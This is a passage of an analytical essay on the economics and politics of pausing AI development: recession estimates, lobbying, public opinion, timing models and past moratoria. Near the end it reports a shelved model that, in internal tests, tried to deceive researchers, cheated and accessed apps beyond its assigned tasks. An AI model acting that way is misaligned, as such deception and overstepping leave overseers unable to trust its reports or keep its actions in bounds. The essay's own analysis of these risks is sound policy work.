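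Some businesses might even gain from a pause. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and factory construction fell by 22% in the past year. High interest rates probably explain part of this, and they would fall if the AI boom ended. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, similarly argues that the resources now going into AI would otherwise be used elsewhere. However, a builder who might get a factory contract after a pause is much less likely to lobby than a company about to lose its data centre.

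The economist Menzie Chinn estimated how falling share prices would affect consumer spending in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026). He used research suggesting that Americans spend about 2.7 cents less for every dollar they lose on shares. A lasting fall of $3 trillion, one of the cases he considers, would reduce consumer spending by about $80 billion, or roughly 0.35%. Spending had grown by 2.5% over the previous year, so it would still grow, but more slowly.

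Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, expects a pullback in AI investment to reduce American growth by about 0.3 percentage points. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that Taiwan and South Korea, which supply much of the equipment, would suffer more. The firm doesn't expect an American recession as long as demand for AI services stays strong, because developers would then finish the data centres they had started. Demand might well hold up under a freeze, but a general withdrawal would remove it immediately.

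### How it could be worse

Other forecasters expect more damage. In October 2025 the consultancy Oxford Economics estimated that a technology downturn would reduce American growth to 0.8% in 2026, which it called "flirting with recession", according to Fortune (2025). The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, also attributes more growth to the boom than Furman does. Its *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* estimates that AI investment and the spending encouraged by higher share prices are together adding over a percentage point to growth.

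The biggest danger missing from these estimates is probably the debt behind the data centres. Columbia Business School warns that this debt spreads AI-related risk through the financial system in ways that are only starting to become clear. If a pause caused several large borrowers to default at once, their lenders might have to lend less to housebuilders and shops as well. Neither Furman's simulation nor Chinn's estimate includes such a chain of defaults. Chinn acknowledges that a disorderly fall in the markets would create uncertainty and reduce spending further, and he leaves the total effect open.

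On 16 November 2026, Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh described three scenarios for AI that the Fed's staff are studying, and stressed that they were not forecasts (Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026)). In one, AI disappoints investors, share prices fall, growth slows and unemployment rises. By that day, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had fallen more than 10% from its record on 6 October, according to 凤凰网's *美联储主席警告：美国AI热潮若落空，美股恐大跌、失业率攀升* (2026).

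Economists surveyed two weeks later still expected growth to continue, and their most common answer for the start of the next recession was 2029 or later. But they thought a collapse in AI spending would be its most likely cause, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). This is compatible with Furman's result, because a collapse could be the most likely cause of a recession even if it would usually not cause one.

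### Share prices in a two-year pause

These estimates all assume that the boom ends because investors lose confidence or money. Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, has modelled a pause imposed by governments. In his scenario, an international agency restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90%, and AI capabilities improve at a fifth of their previous speed.

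His central estimate is that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would immediately fall by 27.8% and still be 17.6% below its starting level a year later. Chipmakers would lose 56% at first. Companies in the index outside the AI sector would lose 12%, but recover almost all of it within a year.

The length of the pause makes little difference to the immediate fall, which is 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year one. This is because McCluskey expects regulation to continue after the pause and halve the speed of progress. In his model, AI companies' revenue in 2040 is $26 trillion with a pause and $201 trillion without one. Only about 0.3% of the revenue lost by 2040 is lost during the two-year pause itself, so his estimate mainly measures the cost of many years of slower progress afterwards.

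The size of the fall also depends on how much investors expect from AI. McCluskey assumes that without a pause, markets in 2028 would expect economic growth to reach 30% a year by 2040. The $201 trillion is more than the world now produces in a year. If AI is just one of several important technologies and most of its value comes from existing models, the fall shrinks to 18.9%. If AI dominates growth and depends heavily on new training runs, the fall is 35.9%.

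McCluskey has a financial interest in the question, as he says about a third of his wealth is in the chipmaker Micron. He has been selling 1% to 2% of his AI shares each week, partly because a debate about a pause could lower their price. He has also donated to groups that are preparing for a pause. His sales are a small example of how the prospect of a pause can discourage investment before any government acts.

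In his model, American shares lose about $20 trillion in value. At Chinn's 2.7 cents per dollar, consumers would spend about $540 billion less, a little over 2% of current spending. That would cancel out most of a year's growth in consumption. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute uses a slightly smaller effect, in which a $10 trillion fall reduces spending by about 0.65% of GDP. *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026) also projects substantial declines in consumption if the S&P 500 falls by 25% or more. A pause could therefore cause a recession by lowering share prices, even if the end of data-centre construction would not cause one by itself.

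This pressure comes from what investors expect AI to earn, not from what companies have already spent, so it could fade without a pause. *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* (Ma, 2026) reports a Capital Economics prediction that the S&P 500 will be 17% below its October 2026 peak by the end of 2027. If investors had already lowered their expectations that far, a pause would cause them smaller losses. McCluskey himself expects only "medium-sized political pressures" to weaken a pause, alongside strong pressure for one from voters worried about their jobs.

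### Could reliance on AI weaken the institutions that might stop it?

Lobbying changes what a government wants to do. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that reliance on AI could also reduce people's ability to influence their governments.

Governments respond to citizens partly because of elections and laws and partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Companies need workers and customers. If AI does more of this work, governments and companies need people less, and people lose bargaining power. A strike doesn't threaten an employer with no human staff. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies might come to resemble an oil-rich state whose rulers can safely ignore the population.

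The losses can reinforce one another. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying for favourable laws, and those laws let them replace more workers. Competition makes it hard for any one company or country to hold back. This can happen without any AI system planning a takeover, and each decision may look sensible at the time. A parliament might keep the legal power to order a pause, but the people who wanted one would eventually have little means of making it act.

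In Coate and Morris's model, investing gives the firm a stronger reason to lobby. Kulveit and colleagues add that the public could become less able to oppose the firm. That would make the model's one-sided lobbying more realistic over time.

There is little sign of this in public finances so far. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes bring in about 85% of American federal revenue, so the government still depends heavily on people having jobs. The comparison with oil also has exceptions, such as Norway, which was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. People might also use AI to organise campaigns and monitor officials, although wealthy companies could do the same on a larger scale. The argument would be stronger if governments got much more of their revenue from AI companies and less from wages.

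### Voters and neighbours

Most Americans would currently prefer AI to develop more slowly. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Even as AI use spread, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about it rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, according to the Pew Research Center. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence, cites an NBC poll in which 26% viewed AI positively. Sacks concedes that AI may be unpopular but argues that economic growth is popular.

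Public opinion can defeat industry lobbying. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which several large technology companies had supported. Trump then tried to bypass Congress in December with an executive order against state AI laws. But AI companies focus on AI policy all the time, while few voters choose a candidate because of it.

Local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of American data-centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025, according to Data Center Watch, a research project. Residents mostly object to higher electricity bills, water use and noise. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data-centre construction, which Sacks described as part of a "fit of pessimism", according to Fortune (2026). After the November 2026 elections, the governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, also sought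 a pause on new data centres, EconoTimes reports. Her victory shows that a candidate can win in a state with many data centres and then seek a pause on building more, though not that voters chose her for this reason.

Data centre jobs may not create a lasting local lobby either. Bove cites an estimate by the American Edge Project, a pro-technology group, that planned data centres will create 4.7 million temporary jobs but fewer than 700,000 permanent ones. Local support is therefore likely to weaken once construction ends.

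People who oppose a data centre near them may be happy for it to be built elsewhere, and may still use AI every day. Blocking construction slows the industry's growth but takes nothing away from existing users. A general withdrawal of AI would take away tools they already use, and the GPT-4o case showed how quickly users can object. Most poll questions are about whether AI should develop more slowly, so the results are better evidence of support for a freeze than for switching off existing systems.

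## Is it better to hold back early or late?

Holding back early is easier, because fewer people have built anything around AI and fewer companies have a reason to lobby for it. But it means acting on weaker evidence, which is Collingridge's dilemma. Economists have modelled this trade-off, and their answers depend largely on how people find out about a danger. A delay helps if time and testing can reveal the danger, but people may learn nothing from waiting if only widespread use reveals it. The better arguments for waiting also concern the development of new models, which few users have built anything around yet.

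### Adopting slowly in case of a disaster

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) describes an economy in which each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster but may be dangerous. If it is dangerous, a disaster will eventually reveal this, and from then on the technology does more harm than good. Each sector using it then has a probability η (eta) of being unable to switch back, in which case it suffers the harm permanently. One example is a school system that can't get rid of chatbots after learning that they harm pupils' education.

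In their model, a sector should use the new technology in a given year if

αN − O > μλη × [O ÷ (ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)N ÷ (ρ − gₙ)].

The left side is this year's gain. O is what the sector produces with the old technology, N is the quality of the new technology, and α measures how well it suits this sector. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck. μ is the current probability that the new technology is dangerous, and λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would occur if it is. The product μλη is the probability that a disaster traps the sector this year.

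The square brackets contain what a trapped sector loses. The first term is all the future output of the old technology, which grows at the rate gₒ. The second is all the future harm beyond the new technology's output, which grows at the rate gₙ. δ is the yearly harm per unit of N. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus the growth rate turns an endless series of yearly amounts into a single sum in today's terms.

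Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a technology that has a 20% initial probability of being dangerous and, if it is, causes a disaster after 20 years on average. Output grows by 2% a year with the old technology and 2.6% with the new one, the discount rate is 4%, and η is one half. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that the technology is dangerous, which falls to 5.3% by year 30 if no disaster has happened.

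In year 30, a sector should adopt the new technology if the harm would be twice the technology's output, but wait if it would be three times. If the old technology produces 100, the new one produces 119.7, a gain of 19.7. The probability of getting trapped that year is 5.3% × 5% × 50%, or about 0.132%. If the harm would be twice output, a trapped sector would lose old output worth 100 ÷ 0.02 = 5,000 and suffer net harm worth 119.7 ÷ 0.014 = 8,550. The expected loss is 0.132% of 13,550, or 17.9, which is less than the gain. With harm of three times output, the expected loss rises to 29.2, which exceeds the gain.

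If the new technology instead improves by 3.8% a year, it produces 171.6 by year 30, and the gain in the same sector is 71.6. But the harm would grow almost as fast as people discount it, so the present value of the net harm is 171.6 ÷ 0.002 = 85,800. The expected loss is 119.9, which exceeds the gain, so the sector should not adopt this technology at year 30, though it should have adopted the slower one. Acemoglu and Lensman find that the last sectors should adopt after about 40 years with the slower technology and almost 60 with the faster one. The first sectors should still adopt the faster one earlier, after about 9 years instead of 18 by the same equations, because its benefits also arrive sooner.

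The result depends heavily on the assumption that a trapped sector stays trapped forever. If it could always escape within 20 years, the expected loss in year 30 would be only 4.9 with the slower technology and 6.6 with the faster one. The sector should then adopt either technology, and faster progress would strengthen the case for adoption. None of the AI withdrawals so far resembles a permanent trap, and most AI equipment wears out within about six years. The loss of a skill or a change to a school system might last much longer.

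In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the harm. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so the platform has little reason to adopt last. In the model, temporarily barring the technology from the sectors where it could do the most harm, while leaving other sectors free to adopt it, can be better than no regulation.

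### If rebuilding makes it harder to switch back

Nobody has measured η. Acemoglu and Lensman assume it is one half in their illustration and keep it fixed, however much a sector has built around the technology. Letting η rise with complementary investment goes beyond their model but connects it to the question of pausing.

Suppose the sector from year 30 can rebuild its work around the slower technology. Rebuilding raises its output with the new technology by 10%, but also raises the probability of being trapped after a disaster from 50% to 90%. The sector's firms bear 70% of any harm.

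| | Use it, rebuild nothing | Rebuild around it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain over the old technology | 19.7 | 31.7 |
| Expected yearly loss to society | 17.9 | 30.2 |
| Net gain to society | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Expected yearly loss to the firms | 11.1 | 18.0 |
| Net gain to the firms | 8.6 | 13.7 |

Society does slightly better if the sector uses the technology without rebuilding anything, even before counting the cost of rebuilding, but the firms do much better if they rebuild. In this example, a regulator should therefore allow the technology and restrain the investment, for instance by requiring firms to keep the old method in working order. The difference for society is small, and if rebuilding raised the probability of being trapped to only 70%, society would gain from it too.

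A rising η can also turn a sound decision into a bad one without any new evidence. Even if the sector rebuilds nothing, η rises as staff gradually forget the old method. Once it passes 55%, the sector should stop using the technology. In the original model, it can stop for free at any time before a disaster. In practice, the forgetting that raises η also makes leaving more expensive, so the sector has to notice the problem early.

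### When only use reveals the harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this lab learning and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using the technology. Under learning by doing, a society that doesn't use AI learns nothing about its harms, so delay has a drawback that Acemoglu and Lensman's model leaves out.

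Gans's model has two periods. Suppose AI brings benefits of 10 a year and there is a 22% chance that it also does harm of 50 a year. Using it everywhere for a year has an expected value of 10 − 11 = −1, so nobody should use it if there is no prospect of learning.

But a year of full use reveals whether the harm is real. If society can then stop, it expects to lose 1 in the first year and has a 78% chance of gaining 10 in the second. The expected total is 6.8, so it should adopt AI immediately.

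If society can't stop using AI once it has adopted it, full adoption loses an expected 1 each year. A partial trial can still be worthwhile. If AI is harmful, using it in 40% of its possible applications gives a 40% chance that the harm shows up. A year without visible harm lowers the probability of danger from 22% to about 14%, which is low enough to justify expanding. The trial loses an expected 0.4 in the first year and gains an expected 1.1 in the second, after accounting for the chance that society gets stuck with a harmful technology.

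Irreversibility doesn't always favour waiting. In Gans's model, it makes an optimist more cautious, but a pessimist who would otherwise do nothing may have reason to try AI on a small scale. He also argues that laboratory tests are poor at detecting harms that depend on how people respond. For example, a new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change behaviour once millions of people use it.

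This logic works best for harms that start small and stop when people stop using the technology. It works badly if the first clear sign of danger is an irreversible catastrophe. For ordinary harms, separating use from dependence can reconcile the two models. An insurer that has bought only licences can learn a good deal about an AI system's mistakes while its clerks still know the old method. But it won't learn what harm results when every insurer relies on the same system, and that harm may be larger.

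### A speed limit

People learn in both ways at once, and an AI company usually knows more about its product than the regulator does. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) argue that a regulator in this position should cap how far the technology may spread by each date and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. In the terms used here, the cap is an expansion limit that can loosen over time.

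For example, a regulator might allow an AI system in 10% of hospitals in the first year and 25% in the second if no serious harm appears. The company may deploy the system more slowly than the cap allows, but not faster. The regulator sets each cap at the level where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself and had only the information it has now.

Their first theorem is that no other policy gives society a better result in the worst case, considering everything the company might know and how much it might favour risk. If the company has no private information, it expands to the cap, which is what the regulator wanted. If it stops below the cap, at 6% of hospitals, it has probably seen something worrying or expects to learn something soon. The company cares less about harm than society does, so anything that makes it hesitate should worry society more. Acting on its private knowledge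 can therefore only improve on the regulator's plan.

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep its word. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe three ways a policy can unravel. The company may behave strategically to influence future rules. The regulator may rule out the possibilities that had justified the original policy. Or the regulator may lose its reason to follow through as the technology spreads.

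A regulator might threaten to tax AI heavily once more than half of hospitals use it. In the model, however, nobody can scale the technology back. Once 60% of hospitals rely on it, the tax would punish them without reducing AI use, and the regulator would prefer to drop it. A company that foresees this will ignore the threat. A speed limit avoids the problem because it restricts only the next step. If the technology can spread only to a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only policy that keeps the worst-case guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it.

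This is a strong result, but it assumes that the regulator's aims never change and that the regulator can enforce the cap perfectly. The first assumption fails in Coate and Morris's model, where investment gives firms a reason to pay politicians, and a politician who accepts the money will raise the cap for reasons unrelated to safety.

Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because stronger models had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a lot. They don't conclude that governments should have started holding back early. What happened after the letter is evidence for learning by doing, but it doesn't prove that the risk was small at the time.

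### The case for waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for moving fast at first and pausing late. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building AI far more capable than humans to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Patients die without the operation, so the question is when to have it.

He counts only the interests of people alive today, whose remaining life expectancy is about 40 years. He supposes that successful superintelligence would cure ageing and leave everyone with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never, launching increases life expectancy unless the risk of killing everyone exceeds 97%. That limit depends heavily on the cure, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years.

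Waiting can be worthwhile if safety research reduces the risk over time. Suppose the risk is 40% and research cuts it by a tenth each year, while 2.5% of people die each year from other causes. The first year of waiting raises the chance of success from 60% to 64%, a relative gain of almost 7%, which exceeds the 2.5% lost to deaths. Once the risk has fallen to about 20%, another year raises the chance of success only from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5% that just offsets the deaths. The best delay is therefore about seven years. A long delay makes sense only if research progresses at a moderate rate, because very slow research gains too little to justify waiting and very fast research soon makes the risk small.

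In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom summarizes his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that we should develop the capability quickly, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He leaves out future generations, whose interests could justify a much longer delay, and he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. Although his pause comes late in development, it is early in one respect, because most people have not yet built anything around the finished system.

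Gan provides a scenario for testing when to pause. A developer takes 18 months to get from a model that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. Without a pause, the probability of losing control of AI during that time is 75%. The developer can pause once, for 12 months, and move the computing power from capability research to safety research. Unlike under the harsher policy described earlier, customers are still served throughout, with the same 45% of computing power as before, but they get every improvement a year late.

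Gan adds up the danger as a cumulative hazard H, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of 1.39. Each month of the pause produces enough safety knowledge to reduce all later danger by about 17%, so a year-long pause leaves 11% of it. If the pause starts immediately, H falls to 0.15, plus about 0.01 for the danger from the current model during the pause, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 15%.

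Waiting to hold back helps if stronger models make safety research more productive, or if lessons from weak models don't carry over to strong ones. Gan compares four versions of the scenario.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge still useful by the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
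| Three times higher | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Only the last version gives a meaningful reason to wait, and the gain is three percentage points. Waiting too long loses more than that. Without a pause, three-quarters of the danger falls in the final three months, and a late pause can't undo danger that people have already faced. In the version where research stays equally productive and all of it remains useful, a pause that starts after month 16.7 increases the total risk, because it prolongs the use of a model that is already dangerous.

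A limit on the danger in any single month narrows the choice further. In the last version in the table, with a limit of about 14% a month, only a pause starting between months 13.5 and 15.8 works. An earlier pause produces too little lasting knowledge, and a later one starts after the developer has already broken the limit.

These inputs are again judgments, and many researchers think the danger is far lower than 75%. "Early" in this scenario means after AI has automated software engineering, so the result doesn't show whether a pause should have begun years before. Because the policy is a freeze, the best date depends on safety research and almost not at all on complementary investment.

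### Other reasons why delay matters

A pause may get harder each year even if nobody rebuilds anything around AI, partly because computing power keeps growing. Two countries that agree to stop development still accumulate chips, so the longer the agreement lasts, the faster either could advance by breaking it.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a country six months behind the leader. At first, it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, rather than six, because it progresses mostly by copying the leader and has less left to copy as the gap closes. After both have paused for a year, it could secretly catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years, in 5.7. This gives the leader less time to notice and respond, so inspections have to be more intensive and cost more. In Gan's example, after about 19 months they cost more than the agreement is worth to the countries.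 That date depends on values Gan assumed, some of them without any evidence to guide the choice.

Growing computing power can also make an early pause safer. In one case of Gan's other scenario, safety research achieves nothing, but a year-long pause at the start still reduces the risk by almost five points because the developer resumes with more chips and spends less time at each dangerous stage. A pause that starts after month 12.8 increases the risk. The earlier caveat about catching up too quickly still applies.

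Competition can remove the value of waiting. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers rivals racing for a prize that only the winner gets. Suppose the winner gets 50, but deployment by either of two companies creates a 10% chance of a disaster in which each would lose 1,000. A company that deploys first expects 50 − 100 = −50. If it waits and its rival deploys, it expects −100. It should therefore deploy even though it expects a net loss. A larger disaster wouldn't change this, because the company would suffer it either way.

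The argument assumes that the rival will go ahead regardless. If both companies can still agree to wait, each compares −50 with zero, and a large enough disaster gives both a reason to hold back. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who look at the situation before a race begins and find that cooperation can be stable. Holding back early may therefore be easier simply because the race hasn't started.

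Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), however, argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that slowing technology down can increase the total danger. If each level of technology carries its own yearly risk, the total risk at a level grows with the time spent there. At a level with a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, the chance of one is about 18% over 20 years and about 10% over ten. Stopping forever at such a level would make a catastrophe practically certain.

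Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument requires that safer levels of technology lie ahead and that all technologies speed up together. They say it doesn't settle what happens if one technology moves ahead of the others, as many people fear AI will. It also leaves out the risks that come from each new step. A slower pace spreads those risks over more years without increasing them. The argument does give a reason to choose carefully where to stop, because holding at a fairly safe level for an extra year does little harm, while holding at a dangerous one may do more harm than good.

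These reasons would all apply even in a country whose firms had bought only AI licences. Most of the reasons concern developing new models rather than withdrawing existing ones. So a government that found it harder to pause development in 2028 than in 2026 would have learned little about whether its economy could still stop using AI.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the 1970s, biologists held back early, when they had just learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. The signatories had no proof of danger, but they feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease.

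Researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists and others met at Asilomar in California and recommended that most of the work resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments and a few kinds still off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as laboratories gained experience and the feared accidents didn't happen. The agency's scientists also tested one of the fears by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, and found the result much less infectious than the virus itself.

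The pause lasted about seven months and caused little disruption. The method was only a couple of years old, no company sold anything made with it, and the researchers could work on other experiments. A similar pause today would be much more disruptive if it covered production, because bacteria and yeast with added human genes make most of the world's insulin, and manufacturers have largely stopped extracting insulin from pigs and cattle, the old fallback. American regulators approved the first insulin of this kind in 1982, so the period when a complete halt would have caused little disruption lasted less than a decade.

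The moratorium doesn't prove that early restraint prevented a disaster. The experiments may have been safe anyway, in which case the pause provided reassurance but delayed research by some months. Biologists learned more about the danger from the later tests and supervised experiments than from the pause itself, as Gans would expect. The case also doesn't show that AI companies would behave the same way. The biologists were a small community, depended largely on public grants, gave up a few months of research, and agreed to stop partly because they expected to start again soon. AI developers have investors and rivals, and they have data centres to pay for.

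## What would make a pause easier to carry out?

Holding back a new model before its release causes little disruption, because no customer has built anything around it yet, but it doesn't affect the AI people already use. The most practical way to make withdrawing that AI easier is probably to keep people able to do the work without it, which also helps during ordinary outages. Limits on data centres slow one kind of investment built around AI, though builders can move elsewhere. Paying the owners of such investments for their losses in a pause may reduce their opposition, but expecting to be paid can also lead them to invest more.

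### Holding back a model before release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks in internal tests. According to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model. Beaumont (2026) explains in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI had to weigh the model's increased persistence at finishing tasks against unauthorised behaviour.

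When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, customers lost nothing they had been using. GPT-6 Astra, launched earlier that month, stayed on sale, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. By contrast, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2025, it had to bring the model back within days. OpenAI bore the cost of the shelving, mainly some weeks of sales of a better product. This was one decision by one company, made the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, which gave OpenAI an extra reason to look careful.

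The US government has also slowed releases. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval for each customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Like the speed limits in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, this restricts only the next step. Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls (Fortune, 2026). It had launched both that June and restored access by late July, so few customers can have reorganised much around them.

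### Slowing the developers

Holding back a finished model does little to slow development if the company can use it internally to build the next one. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation that would partly prevent this (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei 2026). Developers could not use a much stronger model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a regulator could extend that period. They would also have to assess the risks of new models, submit them to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

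The waiting period is an expansion limit that applies only to AI research. It keeps a developer from reorganising its research around a model that evaluators may still be examining, so withdrawing the model during those weeks would cause little disruption. The drawback is that the developer makes slower progress.

Lifland used a forecasting model to estimate how much the rule would slow AI progress, assuming that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. He estimated that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are midpoints of wide ranges. Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day waiting period. Lifland expects this to delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four, if it applies throughout.

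Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic is delaying pre-training by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its next model from theft and improve the model's alignment. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" given that American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. The delay may therefore have hurt Anthropic's business considerably while barely slowing progress, although Lifland's figure excludes any benefit from the extra security work.

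Companies are reluctant to make such sacrifices alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that developers increasingly agree they may soon need to slow down, but also believe no single company can risk going first. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter about this problem, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they were asking for preparations, not an immediate slowdown.

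Such tools might include ways to check what a rival's data centres are doing. They would reduce the risk of stopping while others carry on, which is a separate problem from idle equipment or lost skills. Governments would probably pay for much of the work, and nobody yet knows how successful it would be.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about how far a slowdown should go. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. None of these reasons concerns money already invested, although Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier.

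### Limits on new data centres

Governments can also limit complementary investment directly. New York became the first state to halt new data centres on 14 July 2026, when Governor Hochul ordered a pause of up to a year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). The order covers projects that need more than 50 megawatts, while officials study their effects on the electric grid, water, air quality and climate goals. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that more than 12 gigawatts of large projects were seeking grid connections in the state. Even if all of these were AI data centres that would otherwise have been built, they would amount to less than 7% of the 183 gigawatts that Van Nieuwerburgh expects nationally by 2032.

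Most of the limits that have taken effect are local. The city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 in November 2026 to extend its moratorium on data centres until the end of June 2027. Voters decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres that year up to 4 November, and favoured tighter controls in 46 (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Builders, landowners and construction workers bear most of the cost, since residents can still use AI that runs elsewhere.

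State and local limits mostly have local aims. The main proposal to slow AI itself is a federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which Congress has not passed. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's office describes it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". Construction of AI data centers would stop until Congress passed a law on AI that expressly ended the moratorium, according to Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Unlike New York's halt, which ends unless someone renews it, the federal one would continue by default.

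Singapore's moratorium on new data centres shows how building can move elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving them in 2019 because of their energy use and carbon emissions, and lifted the moratorium in 2022 with new environmental requirements, according to Chow, Lai and Liu. The credit-rating firm Moody's said neighbouring Malaysia benefited directly (The Star, *Moody's Ratings*, 2024). One operator, GDS, invested about $3 billion in two data centres in Johor, across the border. Johor's capacity rose from about 10 megawatts to between 1,600 and 2,000 in four years, according to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons. That count includes early-stage projects, and much of the growth came after Singapore lifted its moratorium, so cheaper land and the AI boom probably explain part of it.

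Whether this is a failure depends on the aim. If New York wants to protect its own grid, it succeeds when a data centre moves to Texas. But the move doesn't help keep a later withdrawal practical, because the country still ends up with the same equipment. A move abroad is worse, since the American government would also lose the power to switch the equipment off. According to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, the federal bill tries to prevent this by banning exports of AI chips to countries without similar protections.

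A moratorium may also make existing data centres more valuable, because their owners would face less new competition. It only indirectly affects the software, training and reorganisation that make it hard for users to stop using AI.

### Keeping a way to work without AI

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to have an exit plan for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. They must be able to stop using the service without disrupting their business or harming their customers. They must also identify alternatives, test the plan and review it regularly. The contract must include a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service. Firms pay for the planning, and probably pass some of the cost on to customers.

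Plans like these would have helped the Pentagon, which needed seven months to replace Claude. They would help much less in a general withdrawal, because a bank can meet the requirement by arranging to switch to another supplier, which may also offer AI. If every bank names the same two alternatives, the plans could fail together even when only one model is at fault. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own computers may have no supplier to leave. Regulators could close part of this gap by requiring critical tasks to have a fallback that uses no advanced AI.

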